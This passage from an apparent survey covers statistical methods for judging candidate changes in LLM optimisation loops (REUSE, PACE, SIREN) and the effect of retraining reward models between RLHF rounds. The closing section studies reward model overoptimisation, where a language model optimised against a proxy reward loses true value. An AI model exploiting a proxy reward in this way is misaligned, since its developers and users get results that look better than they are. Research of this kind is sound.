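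REUSE therefore suits large test sets. Sun and colleagues tried it with 2,000 and 10,000 items, in loops where a language model revised a program for classifying forest land over 200 rounds. The share of accepted changes that were not real improvements was 0% with REUSE and up to 20.7% with other methods, and REUSE's final programs were almost exactly as good as those from the best alternatives.

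*PACE* (Shawn, 2026) uses a less demanding test based on betting. It compares a candidate with the baseline one item at a time, ignoring items that both get right or both get wrong. The test starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 for each win and by 0.5 for each loss, and accepts the candidate if the stake reaches 20. Eight wins in a row at the start are enough. The test can stop as soon as the stake reaches 20, because a candidate no better than the baseline has at most a 5% chance of ever getting there.

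When no real improvement was available, simple acceptance adopted 13 to 21 changes per run and PACE adopted fewer than one. PACE also found a real improvement that Shawn had planted, but it was a large one that raised accuracy by more than 50 points. When a loop progresses in smaller steps, strict tests can lose much of the real gain. In Hu and Tang's study, using a conventional significance test with 16 items lost 7 to 12 points of true gain on TREC.

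The 5% limit in PACE applies to each candidate, so 100 useless candidates could still lead to five false acceptances. The limit also assumes that the test items did not influence the candidate, which is no longer true once a loop reuses them. Shawn treats this problem as a matter for experiments rather than theory, while the proof in REUSE covers it.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents SIREN, a method for reporting performance after a search has ended. SIREN freezes a shortlist of prompts, then splits a separate pool of test items in half ten times. Each time, it uses one half to weight the prompts and the other to score them, and it averages the results across splits. On mathematics and law questions, the usual practice of reporting the best prompt's score overstated the reference value by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, while SIREN was within 0.2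 points.

Not all of that difference is inflation, because the reference is the expected result of SIREN's own weighting. With the settings in the experiments, a prompt that gets 40% right receives only about 1.1 times the weight of one that gets 30% right. SIREN's result is therefore close to the shortlist's average, and the best prompt may really be better than that. The guarantee also takes the completed search as given, so it no longer holds if the developer uses the result to start another round on the same items.

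### Retraining the reward model between rounds

In reinforcement learning, developers can retrain the reward model between rounds on comparisons of the language model's latest responses, as Bai and colleagues proposed. Gao and colleagues use their formula for true value, $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, to estimate how much this helps. Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. If training covers the same distance in $k$ equal rounds, each with a new reward model, the total is

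$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k).$$

Retraining therefore adds $\beta d \log k$ to the true value. It reduces the loss that Gao and colleagues attribute mainly to unfamiliar responses, because each new reward model was trained on responses like those it now scores. The $\alpha$ term does not change, because it reflects the effect of selecting on ordinary noise, which every new reward model also has. In the running example, replacing the reward model with an equally noisy one would leave the winner's score 1.25 too high in every round.

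New comparisons can still reduce this part if developers add them to the old ones, but the same number of extra comparisons would have reduced it without any rounds.

Gao and colleagues did not test the formula, which assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from round to round and that the distances can be added together. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) later ran such rounds in simulation, again with a large reward model in place of people. The harm from optimizing too hard shrank from round to round as the reward models became more accurate, so the coefficients probably don't stay constant. This improvement began to level off after three rounds, and the harm never disappeared. The most robust method was to restart each round from the original language model, though this limited how far training could improve it.
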